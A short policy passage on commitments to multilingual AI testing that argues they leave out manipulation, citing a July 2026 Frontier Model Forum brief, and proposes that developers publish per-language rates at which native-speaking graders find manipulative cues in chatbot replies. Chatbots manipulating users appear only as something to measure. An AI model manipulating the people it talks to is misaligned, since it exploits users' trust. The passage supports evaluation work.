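These accounts of the commitments do not mention manipulation. Testing across cultures and everyday uses could include it, but a company could also keep the promise by translating an exam or a list of harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief cites the commitments as recognition of the gap in multilingual testing, but its recommendations do not cover manipulation.

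Developers could extend the promise to manipulation by publishing, for each supported language, how often native-speaking graders found manipulative cues in a chatbot's replies and how often the graders disagreed. They could include these figures in the progress reports that the commitments already call for.
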